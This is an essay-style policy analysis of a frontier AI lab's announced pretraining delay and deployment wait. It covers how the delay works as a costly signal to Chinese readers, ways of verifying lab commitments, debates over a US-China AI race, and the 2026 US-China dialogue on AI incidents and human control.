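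The training delay almost certainly holds back dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027," put the announcement into its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 1 percent of the lead, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

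The less dramatic 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to each new frontier model. If Anthropic's wait stayed in force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland's group expects it to delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

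Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results. They calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind the new one. These estimates aren't independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. But none of the estimated delays is close to the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

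Olle Häggström was less polite. He had earlier compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrects the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour.

### Four reports in China

Chinese coverage in the first two days was thin, apparently consisting mainly of four news items. Neither the foreign ministry nor the *Global Times* seems to have responded, as both did in September. This doesn't show that Beijing chose to ignore the delay, because discussion on WeChat is hard to search and officials may not have been asked.

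TMTPost published a news flash on the evening of November 30, Beijing time. About an hour later, DoNews published a notice, which it labeled as machine-generated, explaining that the delay was preventive and might last longer. The next morning the business outlet Yicai published *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月* (Fan, 2026), a brief report that linked the decision to the Democrats regaining control of Congress. All four items correctly say that Anthropic had delayed pretraining.

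The fullest account is ifeng's, which retells an article from the American site TechCrunch. Its headline says that Anthropic has voluntarily stepped on the brakes (主动给AI踩刹车), but the article points out that the 14 days fall far short of the proposed 60 to 90, and quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks neither is enough. It also reports that Anthropic had lobbied to limit the government's powers over AI. A company spokesperson responded that Anthropic's view of regulation before harm occurs had changed.

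None of the four Chinese reports mentions export controls or authoritarian states. As with the January essay, their readers learned about the caution but not about the measures against China. Censorship isn't needed to explain the omission, because Johnson's American report doesn't mention China either. The delay was new, while the passage on export controls repeated what Amodei had been saying for almost two years.

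### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon's 1997 distinction between sinking costs and tying hands helps explain what such readers could learn from the delay. A state that sinks costs spends money it can't recover whether or not it fights, so its later incentives stay the same. Tying its hands changes those incentives by adding a penalty for backing down.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal and then back down. They do better on average by tying their hands, because they are penalized only if they retreat. But tying their hands also raises the risk of war, because it makes retreat difficult.

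The same reasoning gives two tests for a lab. Suppose a lab that doesn't intend to accept shared limits would gain $1 billion if others believed it did. An upfront expense is convincing only if it would cost that lab more than $1 billion. A promise is convincing only if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain from breaking it. If that gain is $1 billion and outsiders would notice only one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion. If nobody could ever notice, no penalty is large enough.

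The six-week delay is mostly a loss of time that Anthropic can't recover. The 14-day wait binds the company only weakly. Anthropic adopted it "as an experiment," so it could end the wait without breaking its word, and few people outside the company would know if someone ignored it.

Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) added installment and reducible costs to Fearon's two kinds. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies all four to AI and discusses an earlier delay by Anthropic. To avoid setting off a race, Anthropic had kept its chatbot Claude off the market until OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper, one of whose authors was then on OpenAI's board, treats this as a costly signal of restraint. But Anthropic had explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website, and hardly anyone noticed.

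News agencies noticed the 2026 announcement within hours. It is harder to judge how much Anthropic is giving up than it was with Claude, because it is using part of the delay to protect its own weights, which are probably its most valuable property. CSET would call that a reducible cost. Even a lab that cared nothing for shared limits would want to stop thieves from China or a competitor in California.

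### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a demand for chip controls can undo the effect of a friendly statement. Suppose a reader in Beijing believes the sender wants either limits that bind both countries or limits meant mainly to hold China back, and gives the first possibility a 30 percent chance.

The reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how far each new piece of evidence should move that belief. The reader multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then divides the result for the first possibility by the sum of the two results. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

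| What the reader learns | Likelihood if the sender wants limits on both | Likelihood if it wants to hold China back | Belief in limits on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 30% |
| The sender calls for shared limits | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| It also demands chip controls | 0.3 | 0.6 | 24% |
| Instead of either, a verified halt | 0.3 | 0.02 | 87% |

The statement raises the reader's estimate that the sender is not trying to hold China back from 30 to 39 percent, because 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and 0.27 is 39 percent of the total. The increase is small because a sender who does want to hold China back would often make the same statement. That sender is also twice as likely to demand chip controls, so the demand halves the odds and lowers the estimate to 24 percent, below the initial 30 percent.

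The last row again starts from 30 percent. A sincere sender halts only 30 times in 100, because halting is expensive, but an insincere one halts just twice in 100. The 15-to-1 ratio between these rates persuades the reader.

The example assumes that the reader is certain the halt happened, and that the statement doesn't change how likely either kind of sender is to demand chip controls. A supporter of Amodei would dispute the likelihoods, and much of the argument over his essays is about their ratio. If someone who honestly wants shared limits needs chip controls to get China to negotiate, both kinds of sender are equally likely to demand them, and the demand should leave the reader's estimate at 39 percent.

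In November, Anthropic made the statement, repeated the demand and reported a short delay that most outsiders couldn't check, which was more than a bare statement but less than a verified halt. If the probability of such a delay is 0.5 for a sincere lab and 0.3 for an insincere one, the reader's estimate that the lab is sincere rises from 24 to 35 percent, only slightly above the starting point.

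The result also depends heavily on the reader's starting estimate. A reader as suspicious of Anthropic as Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, might start at 5 percent. The statement alone would raise that to 7 percent, and even a verified halt would raise it only to 44 percent.

Some readers accept both possibilities. In September, Hu Xijin accepted that Amodei was sincere about safety in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (Hu, 2026), whose title means that Amodei wants to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. Hu believed that Amodei also wanted to hold China back, and pointed out that Amodei said so openly in his essay. He used the idiom 一箭双雕, hitting two eagles with one arrow. More proof that Amodei cares about safety wouldn't change the mind of a reader like Hu, who already accepts that. He would need evidence that Amodei was willing to see China do well.

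### What an outsider can check

The public can see whether Anthropic releases a new model, but not when pretraining begins. Labs don't normally publish their training schedules, so the public has only Amodei's word that the original date was in November. Satellite pictures or electricity use wouldn't establish when pretraining began, because a data center that serves customers or runs smaller experiments can look much the same from outside as one training a new model.

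Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, so these evaluators are in a better position to check its promises. They could presumably find out when the training run was due to start and whether staff respect the 14-day wait. This makes a broken promise more likely to come to light, which in the tied-hands model adds to the promise's credibility just as a larger penalty would.

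METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, uses internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Nobody could have established that without internal access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

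The ifeng article gives a different reason for the redactions, that the material was commercially sensitive (商业敏感信息). This change, which may come from TechCrunch, makes a safety argument sound like a business one. The two reasons overlap, since anything that would speed up a competitor is also commercially valuable, but a reader deciding whether Anthropic is sincere would want to know which one it gave.

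The redactions point to a general difficulty in proving that a lab is slowing down. The lab has to show how it works, and the people who most need the proof could use that information to catch up. Fearon found the same problem between states, which may keep their military strength secret even when revealing it could prevent a war. An evaluator such as METR can reassure only readers who trust it.

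Engineers have proposed ways to rely less on trust. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described a system in three parts. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training that inspectors could later retrieve. The developer would keep enough records to show how it had produced that model. Governments would track the supply of chips, so that nobody could train on machines the inspectors didn't know about. Such a system could let inspectors check whether developers were complying with a limit on the size of training runs, without handing the model itself to a rival.

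Verification and export controls interfere with each other when it comes to tracking chips. The Chip Security bill, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to report their location, which would help inspectors verify a future agreement. But smuggled chips are the hardest to track, and the controls give people a reason to smuggle. Jeffrey Ding's objection from May also applies here, since China would be unlikely to accept such monitoring from the country withholding the chips.

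Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that labs may use for AI research, because it thinks this would slow progress more reliably. Amodei prefers to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities, which he thinks rewards companies for making AI safer. Amodei's approach may be the better incentive at home, but someone would have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and Lifland expects such judgments to be disputed even among Americans. Two governments that distrust each other would find it much easier to agree on a count of chips than on the quality of safeguards.

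### Can a company speak for its country?

Even a perfectly verified delay by Anthropic would not commit the United States to slowing down. In September, President Trump had rejected the idea of a slowdown, and in June his administration had forced Anthropic to switch off two models for almost three weeks. A government that can make a lab stop could also press it to start again, or give the work to a competitor, so a Chinese official could reasonably treat the delay as one company's decision.

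*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, had made a related point in July. It warned that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, and said those tools didn't yet exist.

One reply is that Anthropic's conduct matters whoever is in the White House. DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with its models, so a real slowdown at Anthropic would relieve some of the pressure on them, even without a treaty. But six weeks is too short to have that effect, particularly if OpenAI and Google don't slow down too.

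A better reply is that Amodei was asking for a law that would let the government stop Anthropic from training a model. Breaking that law would have far more serious consequences for Anthropic than abandoning an experiment. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested giving the decision to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Democrats, who had just won the House, had named AI regulation as a priority. If Congress passed such a law, foreign governments could monitor a public commitment. But Congress could also repeal the law, and the law would not stop the US government from restricting chips.

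Hu had noticed that Amodei needed the American government to hold China back. Amodei also needs it to slow AI development at home. Washington already restricts chip sales to China but has so far refused to limit American labs. Readers in Beijing can therefore expect his demands against China to have some effect, while his offer of restraint depends on the government changing its position.

### Whether the delay pays

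Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the announcement, raising $81 billion. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news. Sacks had already said in September that giving up some performance for more reliability was simply good business. A company might also postpone a training run because its chips or data weren't ready, and describe the delay as caution.

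A rising share price doesn't show why Amodei acted, and one morning's trading may reflect other news. More damagingly, investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost Anthropic much. If they were right, a lab that cared only about profit could have accepted the same six-week delay, so the delay is weak evidence of which kind of lab Anthropic is.

The pause on releasing new models is more convincing, although it received less attention. Anthropic had finished products that it could have sold, and every week of waiting gives customers time to try a competitor's model. Anyone can also see whether the pause is still in force. The pause also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since a disaster caused by Claude would badly hurt its share price. But a reader like Hu could believe that Anthropic wants to protect customers and the public from misuse without expecting it to let China catch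 up.

Lifland would go much further. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to "signal seriousness to China," and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead and look for ways to slow China down. His plan could therefore also lead to restrictions on China, but only after the United States had paused its own work and the talks had failed. Amodei, in his essay, calls for the export controls now and does not propose a general pause.

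## Effects on belief in a race and on talks between governments

Lifland's plan assumes that an American pause would change minds in Beijing. People who worry about bad translations and imprecise headlines make a similar assumption, that officials base their views of the other country partly on what its labs publish. There is little evidence that they do. Officials and lobbyists do quote lab statements, but often to support something they already wanted.

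### The race story in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear of losing the race back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used that fear to their advantage. That year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

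Military suppliers made the same argument to the Pentagon. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million defense contract in 2022, and the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Under President Biden, many officials came to believe that AGI was close and that whichever country built it first would dominate permanently. His administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT made that belief common. Transformer cites a Wired report that traces much of this work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, later moved to Anthropic.

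The Trump administration kept the idea of an AI race but changed the definition of winning. White House adviser David Sacks defined it as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Anthropic used the race to argue for withholding them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used it to oppose SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests. The firm paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and refers to it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data.

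Belief in a race made AI an urgent issue in Washington. But that belief can support both selling chips and withholding them, so it doesn't explain either policy. Companies with opposite interests then supplied the details of policy.

The history published in Transformer isn't neutral. It is based on a forthcoming paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had already called the race to AGI a misleading story. But the article does disclose that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and the think tank RAND, two of the institutions the article holds partly responsible.

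A reading of a Chinese lab can enter American politics without affecting policy. David Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 proved that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had cancelled the order on January 20, 2025, the day R1 came out and about a week before most of Washington noticed it, so R1 only gave Sacks a better defense of a decision already made.

### How Chinese officials and analysts use American statements

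Foreign influence on Chinese officials is harder to trace, because they rarely say in public which foreign texts influenced them. Some use American lab publications simply as technical evidence, as CAICT did in its report on AI safety.

Others judge American talk about safety by American policy on chips. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, several people at Chinese labs argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would give them access to more computing power, since labs short of it test less thoroughly. The argument suits companies that want chips, but it also explains why Graylin and colleagues expect proposals about loss of control to win little support in China, while proposals on shared threats, such as criminals seeking biological weapons, might win more. Chinese participants also doubted that Washington would keep any agreement it signed.

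They complained most about export controls and American blacklists, ahead of tariffs, and their most frequent request was for the United States to take companies off the blacklists. None of the requests in Graylin's ranking concerned what American executives write. This suggests that essays like Amodei's matter in China mostly as explanations of what the US government is doing.

American statements can also weaken the position of AI safety advocates in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the most direct evidence of an effect in Transformer's account,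 but it is a single remark about a government document, not a lab's.

### Counts and anecdotes

Most of the figures on talk of an AI race measure how often it occurs. OpenAI's submission mentions China 30 times, but there is no figure for earlier submissions or other companies. Duff counted mentions of US-China competition in Chinese articles but didn't test how the articles affected readers.

The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies were warning about China. These figures don't show that the warnings caused the increase, because language models also improved greatly in those years, and the Pentagon would probably have asked for more money even with no rival in mind.

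To separate these causes, researchers could show one group of officials a headline attributing Eddie Wu's superintelligence forecast to Alibaba and another group a headline attributing it to China, then ask both groups how fast China is moving and whether to tighten chip controls. Neither Transformer nor AI Frontiers ran an experiment like this, so their claims about effects on policy rest on anecdotes and plausible reasoning.

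### The race as a misperception

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a race toward decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. In his view, Americans wrongly believe that China is rushing to build AGI, and they respond by rushing themselves and imposing export controls, which gives China a reason to rush.

The AI+ plan does not mention AGI, and Transformer points out that Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which a state push for AGI would require. Chinese labs also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. China's economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which gave one country permanent control over the others.

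One American critic made the security-dilemma argument against Amodei's January essay. Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead because China is autocratic. The critic replied that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, and that Americans should ask whether China is aggressive abroad. The critic argued that Amodei stressed hostility and ignored how American weapons look from Beijing, and so was helping to create the arms race he feared.

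This is a little unfair to Amodei, who did write about China possibly conquering the United States with AI. But he gave the danger of provoking China far less attention than the danger of falling behind it. The spiral is still a prediction. Confirming it would require evidence that Chinese leaders sped up because of what Americans said or did. The complaint Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai is only a hint of that.

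The misperception argument also has a gap. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that Chinese labs, with fewer advanced chips and less capital, would be unwise to bet everything on scale. If the chip shortage is keeping China out of a race to AGI, the export controls are working, and their supporters would expect the race to begin once they were lifted.

### The race as a real rivalry

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on a popular American blog, takes the rivalry as given. It estimates that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. China plans to stay close behind, build up its own chip industry over a decade, and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. Accurate translation would make that plan clearer to Americans but would not end it.

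The essay also argues that most Chinese strategists don't believe in superintelligence, because if they did, a gap of a year or two would alarm them more. Ó hÉigeartaigh would largely agree. Both accounts describe China as concentrating on practical uses of AI, but they differ on whether a contest over factories and drones is dangerous enough to justify holding China back.

Someone can believe in the race and still support safety rules, because by the blog's estimate the rules would barely reduce the American advantage in computing power. It puts safety testing at perhaps $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or a thousandth of the total. Lab employees suggested that delays and paperwork would raise that to about 1 percent. If future rules added another 1 percent, a tenfold advantage would fall to about 9.8. China's access to chips affects the advantage far more.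 The blog cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Selling China advanced chips could reduce the advantage to about 2.

These figures cover modest rules on testing and disclosure. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei now wants labs to wait would cost much more than 1 percent, and later estimates of the American lead are shorter. Still, Astral Codex Ten suggests that American seriousness about safety might help people in China who favor caution. Someone can therefore believe the rivalry is real and also care how Beijing reads American labs.

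If misperception is the main problem, readers who see complete and accurate texts should become less alarmed, and governments that talk to each other should start to relax their restrictions. If the rivalry is real, accurate texts should leave readers as hostile as before, and governments should talk about avoiding accidents while they go on competing. Alibaba's speech fits the first prediction, since the full text removes most of the grounds for reading it as a state program. Amodei's essays fit the second, because Chinese readers liked him less when they saw everything he wrote. A large new supply of chips to China would be a better test than either. Most of the chips should run applications if misperception is the main problem, whereas training runs should get bigger if the rivalry is real.

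### Two names for one dialogue

The two governments' own accounts also diverged. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results. In November, they met in Shenzhen during a summit of Pacific economies.

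| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue (中美人工智能对话) |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents (人工智能事件) |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Shared limits (November) | Trump: some "joint guardrails" | Not mentioned |
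| Human control (November) | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions | Xi: AI always under human control (始终处于人类控制之下) |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American wording for September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's Chinese list. The Chinese side either never agreed to the new name or agreed and then didn't use it.

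Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" because he disliked the word AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). An American who sees "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in a headline may think the two governments are discussing machines far more capable than people, though the name means only that they are discussing AI.

In November, Xinhua's Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting said Trump had proposed more cooperation in "farm products, energy, superintelligence and other fields" (农产品、能源、超级智能等领域). Xinhua translated Trump's word faithfully but used the ordinary term for AI, 人工智能, in Xi's remarks. A Chinese reader who hadn't heard about the renaming could conclude that Trump had offered to develop superintelligence together with China.

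The channel for incidents is the most concrete result, though nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident or what one side must tell the other. The Chinese business magazine Caixin put the channel in its headline, while Xinhua's mentioned only that there were eight results. The American wire story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) added the word "safety," which appears in neither government's description. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed notifications about incidents related to national security, so he may have been thinking more of a cyberattack by one country's AI on the other than of a lab losing control of a model.

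### Guardrails and human control

Trump's public position moved between the two meetings. On September 24 he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," that China felt the same, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ," meaning the Justice Department. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that hours later Xi stood beside Trump and said both countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control. Xi didn't flatly contradict Trump, since human control needn't involve new rules, but he didn't sound content to leave AI where it was.

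According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said after the November meeting that he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint." The same day, Euronews' headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) gave nearly the opposite impression. Both accounts can be true, because a president may reject worldwide rules and still accept a few limits with one rival.

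The Chinese report, from Xinhua, doesn't mention guardrails. It says Xi told the American side that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, prevent AI 安全 risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He used 应当, "should," so this was a proposal. The paragraph on what both sides agreed covers only a plan for stable relations in general. 安全 can mean "safety" or "security," and the mention of human control shows that here it means at least partly safety.

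On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither leader's published remarks contain this agreement, and Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found it in no written statement released after the talks. In 2024, by contrast, both governments stated in writing that Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

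Bessent's words can be read in more than one way. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions." The second phrase would allow an autonomous system to carry out minor actions. Faisal's headline goes further than Bessent, changing "involved" to "in control" and adding "No Autonomous Strikes." Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

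The safest conclusion is that the Americans reported an oral understanding on military AI, but the Chinese did not publicly confirm it. A Chinese official could later say truthfully that Xi had asked for human control of AI in general and had promised nothing about weapons.

### Whether the labs' words reached the governments

On September 23, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's promises, and finally create a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg noticed that Bessent's proposal for notifications resembled these requests.

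The speeches can't have been the source of the channel, because Berkowitz reports that Bessent had worked on it in talks with Chinese officials the previous weekend. The labs may have suggested it to him privately, but the idea was already circulating elsewhere. At the Shanghai conference in July, participants proposed common definitions of AI incidents and rules for reporting them, modeled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea. The Hugging Face breach the same month gave everyone a reason to want such rules.

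Xi's phrase about human control repeated his own government's language. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already called on developers to keep AI always under human control. But Roytburg heard an echo of the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had told the Security Council that AI should demonstrably stay "under our control." Western listeners noticed Xi's phrase because their own experts had begun to say the same thing.

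The White House took up the labs' word "superintelligence," but its list applies the word to every chatbot, while the labs' essays use it to mark a dangerous threshold. "Pacing," the main word of Amodei's September essay, does not appear in the White House's clause on AI or anywhere in the Chinese list of results.

The reported understanding on military AI also resembles the limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic had defended against the Pentagon, but Bessent gave no sign that the company had influenced the understanding.

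### Why the talks continued

In mid-September, the *Global Times* called Amodei's proposals hostile and commercially motivated. Within a week, American and Chinese officials were discussing AI in talks that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. The talks would be hard to explain if the newspaper had been announcing a government decision to reject cooperation on AI.

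Chinese state media could criticize Anthropic for wanting to withhold chips without hurting Chinese diplomats' dealings with Washington, because Trump also disliked the lab and had denounced the same essay. State media also covered the talks favorably. For example, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on a discussion at the Brookings Institution in Washington.

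The AI talks also took place within trade negotiations, where both governments had more to lose, so neither was likely to walk out over an essay by a chief executive. The September results included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of earlier trade arrangements. AI was seventh on the Chinese list of results.

The government restrictions that Chinese visitors and labs complain about most have not eased. One of Xi's main requests in September was that the United States loosen its chip controls, but it tightened them shortly before he and Trump met in Shenzhen, BigGo Finance reports. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of a fragile détente. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, call for regular talks before an emergency. The communication channel could support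 such talks even if the governments expect to remain rivals, as long as each knows what the other means by an incident.
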